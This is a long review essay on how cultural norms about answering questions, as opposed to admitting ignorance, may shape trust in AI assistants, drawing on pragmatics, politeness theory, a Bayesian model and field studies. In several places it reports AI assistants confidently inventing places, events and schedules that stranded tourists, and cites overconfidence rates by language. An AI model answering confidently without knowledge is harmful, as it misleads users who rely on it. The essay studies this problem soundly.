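# Answering or admitting ignorance: how norms differ across cultures and what they mean for trust in AI assistants

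## The question and the words needed to discuss it

A traveller asks a passer-by the way to a hotel the passer-by has never heard of. The passer-by can admit this or make up directions. People in some settings expect the admission, but in others they expect an answer of some kind, because sending the traveller away without one would seem rude or make the passer-by look foolish.

Travellers now put the same sort of question to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that reply in ordinary sentences. *AI is sending people to places that don't exist* (QOSHE, 2025), a repost of a BBC article, describes a trekking guide in Peru who met two tourists on their way to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. They showed the guide a screenshot of a confident, vivid description, and one of them had paid nearly $160 to reach a rural road near Mollepata. *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads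 Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (OECD, 2026) reports that tourists asked ChatGPT about a festival, were told it was taking place, and arrived to find none. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) describes a hotel owner in Tasmania who offered to buy callers beer if they found the springs they were asking about. She was getting about five calls a day about the springs, which an AI-written marketing blog had invented.

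The question is whether people who are used to others answering even when unsure take an assistant's confident answer differently from people who are used to others admitting ignorance. This matters because, as *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) points out, hundreds of millions of people bring everyday questions to these systems, in many languages. One user may check an answer because it includes a phrase of doubt, while another may overlook the phrase, which can be dangerous for someone relying on the answer to follow a path at 4,000 metres.

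### Four links

The argument that human habits of answering affect trust in AI has four links.

1. Groups differ in their answering norms. An *answering norm* is a shared expectation that a question should get an answer even from someone who does not know it. A shopkeeper who guesses at a street rather than disappoint a customer is following one. Significantly more Iranians than English people gave directions to a fictional place, as Collett and O'Shea (1976) found in *Pointing the way to a fictional place*.
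2. Listeners read answers in the light of those norms. Someone who knows that passers-by always point somewhere may ask a second passer-by before setting off.
3. Listeners carry that reading over to machines, and treat an assistant's answer as they would treat a stranger's.
4. Assistants answer confidently when they are wrong, and perhaps do so more in some languages than in others.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. People in two towns may differ in how readily they give directions, yet visitors may trust the directions equally in both. Visitors may learn to double-check what strangers tell them but still treat a phone like a printed map, where politeness and embarrassment play no part. And if assistants were almost always right, or said when they didn't know in every language, a user's misreading of confident wording would do little harm.

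Even if all four hold, the effect could go in either direction. Where people answer even when they don't know, an answer is weaker evidence of knowledge, so a listener used to this might also discount an assistant's confident reply. Formal models of inference make this reasoning precise. The same listener might instead find a confident reply normal and "I don't know" strange, and so prefer an assistant that never admits ignorance.

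A study can support one link in the chain without supporting the others. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people the opening words of AI answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants were more willing to rely on doubtful-sounding openings in Japanese than in English. Earlier linguistic work describes Japanese speakers as routinely using phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so the result fits the idea that people carry a habit from human conversation over to AI. But no participant judged the same words from a human speaker, so the study did not test this carry-over. The study also provides evidence on the last link. Answers that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, worded with near-certainty were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the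 time in Mandarin.

### Terms

*Face* is the public standing that a person claims in an encounter and that others can protect or damage. A village elder who admits in front of his neighbours that he does not know where the clinic is may lose face. The traveller who asked him can make this worse by replying "But don't you live here?" or help repair it by saying that the signs are confusing. Face is one plausible reason for an answering norm. It is also a reason to doubt that people extend the norm to software, since an assistant has no public standing to lose.

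An *epistemic marker* is wording that shows how sure a speaker is. A *strengthener* marks high certainty, as in "It's definitely past the church," and a *hedge* marks low certainty, as in "I think it's past the church." A plain statement, such as "It's past the church," contains neither. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain AI answers even more than on answers with strengtheners.

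"I don't know" is a *non-answer*, a reply that does not supply what the questioner asked for. It differs from a hedge, which qualifies an answer that is still given. A group could hedge constantly and still think it rude to leave a question unanswered, so a study of hedging is at best indirect evidence about answering norms.

*Calibration* is the match between how sure speakers say they are and how often they are right. Suppose a guide says "I'm certain" about ten trails and is right about all ten, then says "it could be" about ten others and is right about five. That guide is well calibrated, although a quarter of the directions were wrong. A guide who says "I'm certain" all twenty times and is right fifteen times is equally accurate but *overconfident*.

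Markers make calibration hard to score because "I think" does not stand for a fixed percentage. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI assistants, use particular markers for particular levels of internal confidence. It notes that people's use of markers varies significantly across cultures, languages and contexts. A speaker who is quite sure may also hedge to be polite.

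*Trust* is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a source, while *reliance* is a behaviour, acting on the source's answer instead of checking it or deciding alone. A walker with no map and a dying battery may follow an assistant's route while distrusting it, and someone who trusts the assistant completely may still check the bus timetable out of habit. Researchers who observe reliance therefore cannot simply report it as trust, or the reverse. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) sorts what users write after an answer in real chat records, and counts a user who proceeds without visibly checking or challenging the answer as accepting it. That user may have looked the matter up in another browser tab, and the paper warns that such labels identify visible acts and leave private trust unknown.

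*Overreliance* is relying on an answer that is wrong. A BBC article reposted by QOSHE describes a couple who climbed Mount Misen in Japan for the sunset, using a schedule from ChatGPT that listed the last ropeway ride down at 17:30. The ropeway had already closed, and they were stuck at the top. If the time had been right, the same behaviour would have been ordinary, sensible reliance.

Researchers can also estimate overreliance without watching anyone get stranded. Rathi and colleagues multiply two rates:

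overreliance risk = (share of strongly worded answers that are wrong) × (share of strongly worded answers that people rely on)

For GPT-4o in English, the figures are 11.26% and 66.34%, which gives 7.47%. This means that of every hundred answers worded with near-certainty, about seven would be wrong and the user would still rely on them. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which is fair when they cannot tell the two apart but too pessimistic when they know something about the subject.

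An AI model *abstains* when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. A model that answered the Peruvian tourists' question with "I can find no canyon of that name" would be abstaining. A model makes a *safety refusal* when it declines because of a rule about content, even though it may have the information, as when a user asks for a way past the guards of a military site. Only abstention resembles the passer-by's "I don't know", but counts of refusals can include both. Biswas and Lin code refusals separately from expressions of uncertainty, which helps, but they define a refusal as declining to answer a request for any reason, so their refusal rate does not measure how often a model admits ignorance.

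### Nation, language and culture

Field studies and surveys on this subject usually compare people by country, while tests of AI models usually compare languages, because translating a prompt is far easier than finding out who would have typed it. Neither country nor language is the same as culture, which is the values, beliefs, norms and customs that a population shares.

People who share a language can belong to different cultures. In an example adapted from *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), a Madrid doctor, a health worker in rural Mexico and an Argentine patient may all type their questions in Spanish. Their Spanish is mostly the same, but their beliefs about health, clinical norms and available resources differ. Tests of AI still usually use language as a proxy for culture, because every prompt is in some language and few describe the user's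 circumstances.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the effects of language and country by comparing prompts in English and in a user's native language, each with and without the name of a country. Naming the country in an English prompt moved the answers of all three models towards collectivist values, which put the group before the individual, and the shifts were large (0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations). Switching to the native language, with the country already named, had a smaller effect that depended on the model. It made the answers of Anthropic's Claude less individualist and those of Google's Gemini more individualist. A difference between a model's Japanese and English answers therefore cannot be treated as a difference between Japan and an English-speaking country, and other models may not show the same difference.

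Values also vary widely within countries. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework, which uses questionnaires to score values such as individualism and *power distance*, the extent to which people accept unequal power as normal. Between 79% and 84% of the variation in these values lay within countries. Grouping the same data into seven kinds of occupation accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, far more than grouping it by country. The paper suggests that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

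Those figures describe sample averages, which hide differences between individuals. Country explains even less of the variation in individual survey responses; Hofstede's own figure, which Taras and colleagues cite, was 4.2%. But Taras and colleagues' finding concerns values, and they allow that country may be the best available guide to other parts of culture, such as customs. Giving a stranger directions is arguably more a custom than a value. The 80% figure is therefore a good reason to expect answering norms to vary widely within a country, but it doesn't measure that variation.

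### What a comparison of two countries can show

Suppose country A has a stronger answering norm than country B, and a survey finds that people in A more often act on an assistant's answers without checking them. The norm may have nothing to do with this result. People in A may have lower incomes and use free, weaker versions of the assistant. They may have had fewer years of schooling, or less experience with search engines and their mistakes. Each of these differences could affect how often people check an answer. A *confounder* is a difference like these, which is correlated with the factor under study and separately affects the outcome.

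Differences in an assistant's accuracy across languages can confound comparisons of trust. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 81% of exam questions correctly in English and 76% in Mandarin when given translated versions of the same questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, accuracy fell from 59% in English to 31% in Japanese. If two people use the same assistant in different languages, the one who trusts it less may be right to do so because its answers are less accurate in that person's language.

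Survey answers are also hard to compare across countries. A translation of "I trust this answer" may be stronger or weaker than the original, and respondents in two countries may use the middle of a rating scale differently. One sample may also represent its country better than the other, for instance if one consists of students and the other of office workers. *Methods in causal inference part 3 measurement error and external validity threats* treats both the measurement and the sampling problems as structural in comparative cultural research, and argues that the usual statistical tests of whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups cannot remove them.

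Statistical adjustment helps up to a point, since a researcher can limit the comparison to people with equal incomes and schooling. But school may be where children learn whether to guess or to admit that they do not know, and in that case adjusting for schooling also removes part of the cultural difference. Whether to adjust depends on what causes what, which researchers cannot determine from the data alone. *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* offers a procedure in which researchers set out their causal assumptions as a model, then use graphical rules to work out which comparisons and generalisations those assumptions permit.

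Rathi and colleagues tested the same people in two languages, which keeps income and schooling fixed. This design varies the language participants read but not the society they grew up in. The participants, 45 for each language pair, also rated their own language skills as advanced and took paid tasks on the online platform Prolific, so they are not a representative sample of people in Japan, France or Germany.

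A closer test of the norm would measure how obliged each person feels to answer. If the people who feel most obliged also interpret an assistant's answers differently than others in their country do, national income cannot explain the pattern, although personal schooling still might. An experimenter could go further and set the expectation directly, telling half the participants that an adviser had to answer and the other half that the adviser could decline.

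## Why people answer without knowing, and what listeners could infer

### Being informative and being accurate

Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, argued that conversation works because speakers cooperate and listeners assume that they do. He described this cooperation as a set of maxims. The maxim of *quantity* is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. The maxim of *quality* is to try to say what is true, and to avoid saying anything one believes false or lacks adequate evidence for. The other two maxims are to be relevant and to be clear.

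According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a speaker who does not know the answer to a question must either say less than the listener wants, violating the maxim of Quantity, or say something without enough evidence, violating the maxim of Quality. In Grice's example, A asks where C lives and B replies, "Somewhere in the south of France." A needs the name of a town and assumes that B is cooperating, so A concludes that B does not know which town.

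If B had invented a town, A would have had no such clue. A teaching outline from Sacramento State lists Grice's four ways a speaker can fail to fulfil a maxim. The speaker can break it quietly, opt out ("My lips are sealed"), face a clash between two maxims, or flout one so openly that the listener looks for another meaning. B's vague reply comes from a clash. A passer-by who makes up directions quietly breaks the maxim of Quality, which is likely to mislead because listeners normally assume that someone who gives a plain answer has good evidence for it. For example, if a driver says she is low on petrol and her passenger mentions a station around the corner, she infers that he has reason to think it is open, unless he adds that he doesn't know whether it is.

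Grice thought Quality mattered more than the other maxims, and wrote that a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says something he believes false. Benton's *Gricean Quality* adds evidence from Grice's unpublished papers, which list "I don't know whether q" as a failure of Quantity and give no matching failure of Quality. On this account, a person who doesn't know should say so, and a norm of answering anyway needs some other explanation. The account may not fit every society. Elinor Keenan's fieldwork in Madagascar led her to question whether people everywhere expect speakers to supply the information a listener wants.

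Philosophers also disagree about how much evidence is "adequate". Sanford Goldberg holds that it depends on what the people in the conversation mutually expect. In a town where everybody understands "It's past the church" to mean "My best guess is past the church", a guess could satisfy Quality without deceiving any resident. Benton disagrees, arguing that Quality is fundamentally about knowledge. He notes that "Is the bank open?" and "Do you know whether the bank is open?" serve the same purpose in conversation, while a speaker who asks "Do you have any idea whether the bank is open?" is requesting less. He also argues that if a guess were good enough, "I don't know" would be an irrelevant reply, yet people find it relevant and helpful.

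Benton concedes that these points do not show that Quality always requires knowledge. They also rest on how English conversation sounds to English speakers, and people in a place with a strong answering norm might not find "I don't know" helpful. A visitor who doesn't know that locals offer guesses as plain statements will be misled whether or not the locals are breaking a rule.

### What "I don't know" does to face

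In *Politeness* (1987), Brown and Levinson set out to explain why people phrase polite remarks similarly across languages and cultures. Drawing on English, Tamil and Tzeltal (a Mayan language), they divided face, or public self-image, into two wants. *Positive face* is the want for others' approval, and *negative face* is the want to act without interference. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it imposes on them, and a refusal threatens the positive face of the person refused.

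A question is a request for information, so "I don't know" partly works as a refusal. A traveller who asks for help and gets none may feel foolish for having picked the wrong person. The answer can also make the speaker look bad (a loss of positive face), since people expect locals to know the area. These two threats predict different behaviour when one tourist asks another for directions. The second tourist has no reputation for local knowledge to protect, so if he guesses anyway, he is more likely to be sparing the asker's feelings than protecting his own image.

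Brown and Levinson estimate how serious a threat is by adding three quantities:

seriousness = social distance + the hearer's power over the speaker + the culture's ranking of the act

The second term implies that saying "I don't know" is harder for a junior employee speaking to a director than for the director speaking to the employee. A difference in answering norms would enter through the third term, because one society may rank leaving a question unanswered as a small lapse and another as an insult. Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* criticises Brown and Levinson for relatively neglecting this term. Unless researchers measure the ranking separately, they can explain any difference in answering norms after the fact by saying that the ranking must have differed.

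Even a serious threat does not force anyone to invent an answer. Brown and Levinson describe a range of strategies, which for this case might run from a blunt "No idea", through "I'm so sorry, I wish I could help", to a hint such as "The man in the kiosk has lived here for years." The last resort is to avoid the threatening act altogether, and giving an answer does that. But a wrong answer can cost face too, if the asker finds out. Brown and Levinson treat speakers as people who weigh such costs, so a natural extension of their account is that a speaker guesses when

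(chance of being found out) × (face lost if found out) < (face lost by admitting ignorance)

A shopkeeper who gives a tourist wrong directions risks almost nothing, because the tourist will probably never come back to complain. The shopkeeper risks more by misdirecting a neighbour.

Studies of real talk complicate this picture, because people also say "I don't know" in order to protect face. Tsui (1991), in *The pragmatic functions of I don't know*, argues that the phrase has several uses besides answering a question, and that speakers often choose it to protect their own face or the other person's. Çiftçi and Akbaş (2021), in *Stancetaking in spoken ELF discourse in academic settings*, examined 14 doctoral examinations in which people with various first languages spoke English. They identified five uses of the phrase:

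- introducing a suggestion
- seeking acceptance
- softening a remark
- checking agreement
- expressing uncertainty

In one exchange an examiner says he doesn't know whether something should directly affect the release of a substance, and the candidate agrees that it shouldn't. The candidate treats the remark as an opinion, although in writing it looks like a gap in the examiner's knowledge.

*Saying "I Don't Know"*, a study of doctors' use of the phrase in video-recorded fertility consultations, describes it as the most direct way to communicate uncertainty, but notes that speakers can use it even when they know. Nguyen and Fox Tree, in *Pragmatic uses of I don't know, boosters, and hedges*, found that people use such phrases differently with friends than with strangers, and differently in speech than in instant messages. Researchers therefore can't measure admissions of ignorance by counting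 "I don't know" in recordings. They have to check what the speaker knew, or ask about something that does not exist.

### Is this account of face Western?

Several linguists, most of them working on languages other than English, argue that Brown and Levinson mistook an Anglo-American idea of the individual for a universal one. *Emic Perspectives on the Positive-Negative Politeness Distinction* (Haugh, 2006) reviews the dispute. Yoshiko Matsumoto, the best-known critic, wrote that Japanese people care most about their position in a group and the group's acceptance, and much less about personal territory. Her evidence includes the sentence "Today is Saturday." It imposes on nobody, yet a Japanese speaker must choose a verb form that reflects the relationship with the listener (*da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*), which is hard to explain if politeness exists to soften threats.

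Defenders reply that social distance and power can make a remark risky even when it imposes on nobody. Haugh finds this reply weak because they do not say whether the remark threatens positive or negative face, and so give up the distinction they set out to defend. Pizziconi's reply is better. She accepts that Brown and Levinson underrate fixed social rules, but argues that Japanese speakers protect both kinds of face much as others do. In her view, cultures differ in what counts as losing face and in how openly people must attend to face. In *About face*, O'Driscoll (1996) also defends the two kinds of face as universal, after revising the account of where they come from.

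Matsumoto's objection only partly weakens the explanation of answering norms. Matsumoto mainly criticizes the idea of negative face, the want for independence, whereas saying "I don't know" mainly threatens positive face, the want for approval. A speaker who cares most about acceptance by the group would have good reason to avoid seeming unhelpful or ignorant.

Sachiko Ide, another Japanese linguist, makes a related but more important criticism. She argues that much polite speech comes from recognising what a situation requires, with little calculation by the individual. A shop assistant, for example, might answer every question because the role calls for it. If people guess because they calculate that it protects their reputation, they should do so less when nobody can identify them, but if they are following a rule attached to their role, they should keep answering.

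Knowing what a society considers polite may not be enough to predict whether its members will answer or admit ignorance. Haugh describes politeness in modern Chinese as a balance between sincerity (*chengyi*) and restraint (*keqi*), which includes restraint about one's own abilities. He watched an Australian guest who wasn't hungry politely turn down biscuits. The host put biscuits on the guest's plate anyway, apparently taking the refusal for restraint and wanting to show that her offer was sincere. The same host might answer a question she is unsure about to show that she sincerely wants to help, or play down what she does know out of restraint.

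### Traditions that praise admitting ignorance

In *Analects* 2.17, Confucius tells his disciple Zilu that knowledge means recognising what you know and what you do not know. In 13.3, he scolds Zilu for speaking too readily and tells him that a gentleman holds back on matters he does not understand.

Plato's *Apology* presents the speech Socrates gave at his trial in Athens in 399 BC. Socrates says he questioned a politician with a reputation for wisdom and found that the man thought he knew things he didn't. Socrates concluded that he was slightly wiser than the politician, because he did not think he knew what he did not know. Craftsmen did better than politicians, since they knew their trades, but their skill convinced them that they also understood other important matters.

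Both texts praise admitting ignorance and show people failing to do it. Confucius had to tell Zilu to admit what he didn't know, and Socrates says that exposing others' ignorance made him many enemies, as a theory of face would predict. A society can honour the ideal in its schools and still expect a host, an official or a passer-by to give an answer. Analects 2.17 is therefore poor evidence that people in China today readily say "I don't know", and the *Apology* is equally poor evidence about Greeks.

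### What an answer tells the listener

Grice's listener can assume that the speaker is cooperating, but this assumption is sometimes wrong. *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* argues that theories of indirect speech need supplementing because speaker and listener may have conflicting goals. The passer-by wants to seem helpful, while the traveller wants to reach the hotel. A careful traveller would therefore consider how often people in the area answer when they don't know.

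Suppose a speaker knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions people ask, and always answers those. When the speaker is ignorant, they answer anyway with probability *g*, which is high where the answering norm is strong. Known answers then make up *k* of all questions, and guesses make up (1 − *k*)*g*. The probability that a given answer rests on knowledge is

P(knows | answers) = k / (k + (1 − k)g)

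This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume the speaker is asked 100 questions and knows the answers to 60 (*k* = 0.6).

| Chance of answering when ignorant (*g*) | Answers from knowledge | Guesses | "I don't know" | Share of answers resting on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 4 | 36 | 0.94 |
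| 0.6 | 60 | 24 | 16 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 |

The speaker knows the same amount in every row, but each answer is worth less as guessing becomes more common.

Now suppose the listener turns to an AI assistant that also knows 60 of the answers but never abstains, so its *g* is 1. If listeners assume it guesses as often as the people around them, one used to *g* = 0.1 will think 94% of its answers rest on knowledge. The true figure is 60%, so this listener overestimates it by 34 points. A listener used to *g* = 0.6 expects more guessing and overestimates it by only 11 points.

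The drawback of this protection is that the listener will waste time checking good answers when the assistant rarely guesses. If the assistant abstains on nine out of ten questions it cannot answer, 94% of its answers rest on knowledge, but a listener used to *g* = 0.6 underestimates that share by about 22 percentage points.

The two overestimates shrink to 9 and 4 points if the assistant knows 90% of the answers, and grow to 51 and 12 points on an obscure subject where it knows 30%. An answering norm should therefore matter most for questions on obscure subjects, such as remote canyons and small festivals, and little for questions about well-known facts, such as the capital of France.

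The model also treats every guess as wrong. If a quarter of guesses are right and both listeners allow for this, they overestimate the share of correct answers by 25 and 9 points when *k* is 0.6. The gap between them is smaller but still there.

Similarly, a listener used to people who say "I think" about everything learns little from that hedge. This may explain why Rathi and colleagues found greater reliance on hedged answers in Japanese.

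Real listeners may not reason this way. They may never have noticed how often strangers guess, or they may notice and ignore it. They can also learn about the assistant directly. Once it has given a listener three wrong bus times, the listener should no longer trust it out of habits formed with people, so any cultural difference should be larger among new users than experienced ones.

### Three predictions for AI assistants

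Suppose people in country A grew up with a strong norm of answering rather than admitting ignorance, and people in country B did not. The theories allow three predictions about how the two groups will treat a confident answer from an AI assistant.

People in A may *discount* the assistant's confident answers, as the formula implies. The best evidence for this would be that individuals who expect other people to guess give those answers a lower chance of being right and check them more often, especially on obscure subjects. These individuals should also respond strongly when they see the assistant abstain. Once it has said it can find no such canyon, they have a reason to believe its other answers, whereas people in B already assumed it would admit ignorance.

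Alternatively, people in A may *accept* the answer more readily, because they value getting an answer and think it rude to question one. They would then prefer an assistant that always answers, rate "I don't know" as a poor reply, and act on confident answers more often than people in B. Researchers would need to see what users do outside the conversation, since politeness might stop someone from typing "Are you sure?" but not from checking a map. If people in A rarely challenge the assistant but quietly check its answers, they are being polite and don't trust it more.

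Or the norm may not carry over to assistants, because a machine has no face to save. Evidence for this would be people in countries A and B responding differently to a human adviser but alike to the same words from an assistant. Without the human comparison, finding no difference could also mean that the two countries never differed, or that discounting and acceptance cancelled each other out.

People could still be worse off if they don't expect the norm to apply to an assistant. The formula depends on how often a source answers without knowing, whatever its reasons, and a machine with no face to lose can still answer every question. People in A would drop the caution they use with strangers and, in the illustrative example, overestimate the assistant by 34 points, as people in B do.

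## Field experiments, recorded conversations and fieldwork

### Directions to a place that does not exist

Collett and O'Shea asked people in Iran and England the way to a fictional place. Nobody could know the way, so in the formula for what an answer is worth, *k* (the share of questions a speaker can answer) is zero. The share of people who gave directions is therefore a direct estimate of *g*, the chance of answering when ignorant.

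Collett and O'Shea tested a popular impression that people in the Near East will give a stranger directions even when they do not know the way. More Iranians than English people did so, and the difference was statistically significant, meaning a gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the two groups behaved alike. The gap could still be modest, and the result does not imply that most Iranians gave directions.

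Collett and O'Shea concluded from experimental evidence that greater mischievousness among Iranians could not explain the difference. One way to test this is to ask for directions to a real place as well as an invented one. A prankster should enjoy misdirecting someone looking for the railway station as much as someone looking for an invented hotel, so if people give good directions to the station, their directions to the hotel are probably not a joke.

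Collett and O'Shea suggested instead that the two groups had different value systems. This suggestion has less support than their main result, because many other explanations remain possible once mischief is ruled out. To support it, a researcher would have to measure the values of the people who were asked for directions and show that those who cared most about hospitality, for example, were also the ones who gave directions.

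It is also unclear why someone would direct a stranger to a fictional place. They may think they recognise the name because it sounds like a place they know, in which case they are mistaken and not following a norm. They may be making a reasonable guess, since a "Park Hotel" is likely to be near the park. Or they may want to end the encounter politely. Collett and O'Shea also recorded how long people spent with the experimenters, which could help to separate these cases. Someone who stops for five minutes to discuss landmarks is probably trying harder to help than someone who waves an arm and walks on.

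They also recorded how much people avoided the experimenters. People who cross the road to avoid a stranger never have to choose between guessing and admitting ignorance. If the English people who most disliked admitting ignorance were also the most likely to avoid the experimenters, those who stayed to talk would seem more candid than English people in general.

Collett and O'Shea examined all three behaviours by sex and social class as well as by nationality. This was sensible, because two street samples with different mixes of shopkeepers and clerks could behave differently even if the two countries had the same norms. Taras and colleagues later found that occupation accounts for more of the variation in some values than country does.

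The experiment is still the most direct evidence for the argument's first claim, that groups differ in their answering norms. But it compared only two countries, so other differences between them, such as street signs or how often people meet tourists, could explain the difference in how people gave directions. The results may also depend on who asked, since people might feel more obliged to help a foreigner than a compatriot. In the fifty years since the study, Iran has had a revolution and a long war, and passers-by in both countries now carry maps on their phones, so neither rate necessarily holds today.

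### Questions and answers in ten languages

Most everyday questions are easier to answer than a request for directions to an invented place. To see how people respond to them, Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared recordings of informal talk in ten languages, some spoken in traditional indigenous communities and others by many millions of people. Mark Dingemanse and Nick Enfield, who was a member of the team, write in *Let's Talk* (2014) that the researchers spent years at sites on five continents, learned the languages and videotaped daily activities. Each researcher then extracted 350 questions with their responses.

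The team measured the time between the end of a yes/no question and the start of the response. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a review of work on conversational timing, gives the average as 208 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) across all ten languages. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at about 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at about 469. In every language the same four things predicted how quickly a response came:

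- whether it answered the question
- whether it confirmed what the questioner had suggested
- whether it included a visible signal such as a nod
- whether the questioner was looking at the other person

Stivers and colleagues argue that cultural differences in the timing of conversation are real but small, and that people everywhere avoid both talking over each other and leaving silences. In their view, anthropologists reported large differences because people are so sensitive to tempo that a difference of a quarter of a second feels like a fundamental difference in style. *Questions and responses in Yélî Dnye, the Papuan language of Rossel Island* finds the familiar priority for fast, cooperative and adequate answers in a language with some unusual features, such as conventional facial expressions that serve as replies.

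The ten languages may not cover the full range of response times. *Expanded transition spaces* cites an analysis of 62 questions in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, in which the average gap before a response was 750 milliseconds. That is about 50% longer than the longest average in the ten-language sample, though the paper cautions that the methods differed. Averages also depend on what researchers measure. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later comparison of 24 languages in which the average gap between turns was only 59 milliseconds.

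#### How often people answer

Companion studies counted the types of response in each language, using a broad definition of a non-answer. *An overview of the question–response system in American English conversation* (Stivers, 2010) includes "I don't know" and "I can't remember" in this category, but also "Maybe", "Probably" and replies that answer only indirectly. In one recording, a man asks whether his friend has seen the basketball player Dennis Rodman, who used to live nearby. The friend replies that Rodman sold his place, which counts as a non-answer even though it implies that the friend has not seen him.

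Brown (2010) made the same counts for Tzeltal, the Mayan language from Brown and Levinson's work on politeness. Hoymann (2010) made them for ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom, a language spoken in Namibia by people with a hunter-gatherer tradition. The last column below gives answers as a share of the questions that got a response.

| Language | Questions | Answer | Non-answer | No response | Answers as a share of responses |
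|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 328 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 80% |
| Tzeltal | 308 | 74% | 19% | 7% | 80% |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom | 322 | 60% | 17% | 23% | 78% |

ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom speakers left far more questions without any response than the other two groups did, but when they responded, they gave an answer about as often. The languages therefore differ mostly in whether a question obliges anyone to speak.

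Hoymann argues that ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom speakers ask questions less coercively. They more often addressed questions to the whole group, and 37% of questions addressed to no one in particular got no response, compared with 15% of those addressed to someone specific. They almost never asked for confirmation, whereas such requests made up 20% to 50% of questions in the other languages. Hoymann connects this to the value that egalitarian hunter-gatherers place on individual independence, and cites similar reports from Botswana, central Africa and Australia. Colleagues told her of African languages whose speakers consider it impolite to ask questions, and of one in Namibia with a special phrase for questioners who really want an answer. No one had studied these cases systematically in recorded talk.

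Silence has more ordinary causes too. Some of the Tzeltal questions that got no response came from children who had no right to a turn in the conversation. Others were offers of a meal, which a polite guest does not answer until the host insists.

None of these percentages measures how often people answer without knowing. If people answer 80% of questions, they could know 80% of the answers and never guess, or know 60% and guess half the time when they don't know, and the recordings would look the same. Most of the questions were also easy to answer. In the American conversations, only 43% of questions mainly sought information, and nearly a third just asked someone to repeat or clarify what they had said. In group conversations, about 85% concerned something the person addressed had special authority over, such as their own plans or tastes.

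#### What a slow "I don't know" suggests

The timing of non-answers is more informative than their number. Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk in detail, call a response *preferred* if it fits what the question asks for. The term describes how people build their replies, not what they would privately like to say. According to Stivers, speakers typically deliver preferred responses quickly and without softening or excuses, while non-answers come later. "I don't know" is itself an excuse for not answering, and speakers often go on to explain why they don't know. People rarely explain why they answered a question, which suggests that they treat answering as normal and failing to answer as something that needs explaining.

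Stivers and colleagues found that answers came faster than non-answers in all ten languages they studied, not only in English. This is good evidence of a shared preference for answering, but not proof, because a delay can have other causes. Someone trying to remember a former neighbour's name may search for a second before giving up, even if he is comfortable admitting that he has forgotten. Indirect replies may also take longer to compose. The excuses people give for not answering are better evidence, since a slow memory does not explain them, but most of the detailed work on excuses concerns English.

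Listeners notice such delays. Dingemanse and Enfield describe an experiment by Felicia Roberts and Alexander Francis, who played American students recordings in which one person asks a favour, such as a lift, and the other says "sure". The experimenters varied only the pause before "sure". Once it reached about half a second, the students began to rate the speaker as less willing. Roberts and other colleagues later found the same pattern in Italian and Japanese. These findings bear on the second link, how listeners interpret answers, but they concern willingness rather than knowledge. If people also treat hesitation as a sign of doubt when they ask for facts, they lose a useful cue with an AI assistant, whose delays depend largely on computing rather than embarrassment.

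Collett and O'Shea's result is compatible with a shared preference for answering. People in both countries may have felt some pressure to answer, and more of the Iranians may have responded to it by pointing somewhere, while more of the English apologised. The ten-language study does count against the idea that people in some societies don't care whether a question gets an answer, while people in others are desperate to give one.

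Some languages also let speakers ease the pressure on a listener by asking only for an opinion or a guess. Brown describes a Tzeltal particle, *mak*, which does this at the end of a sentence, without presuming that the listener knows. In one recording, a visitor who has come for medicines finds the nurse out and remarks to the nurse's sister that she still has to fetch them, *mak*. The sister replies that she supposes so, also ending with *mak*. She may not know, but she isn't deceiving the visitor, because both women have marked the exchange as guesswork. A foreigner who missed the particle could mistake the reply for a statement of fact.

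### Keeping information back in Madagascar

Elinor Keenan's fieldwork in Madagascar describes people who withhold information they have. In one of her examples, A asks where B's mother is, and B replies that she is either in the house or at the market. An English-speaking listener would normally conclude that B does not know which. Keenan reported in 1976 that Malagasy listeners do not usually conclude this, because they do not expect speakers to routinely give others the information they need. Someone who has news that is not yet public gains prestige for as long as others know that he has it and they don't. When information is easy to get, people share it freely.

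Keenan took this as evidence that Grice's maxim of quantity, to give as much information as the exchange requires, does not hold in Madagascar. In *Grice and Universality* (1982), Prince accepts her observations but rejects that conclusion. Prince points out that people everywhere break the maxim, and that Grice's theory depends on this because listeners work out what a speaker means by noticing that he has said too little. The test is therefore whether Malagasy listeners notice such omissions. If B gains prestige by holding something back, A must realise that B could have said more, and A can only realise this by comparing the reply with a fuller one.

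Prince makes the same argument about a second example. Someone asks a man how to open a door, and he replies that if one doesn't open it from the inside, it won't open. Strictly, this would be true even if the door could never be opened, since "if not *p*, then not *q*" does not imply "if *p*, then *q*". Prince assumes that the person who asked still concludes, as an English speaker would, that the door opens from the inside. If so, that person has assumed that the reply was meant to be informative enough to help.

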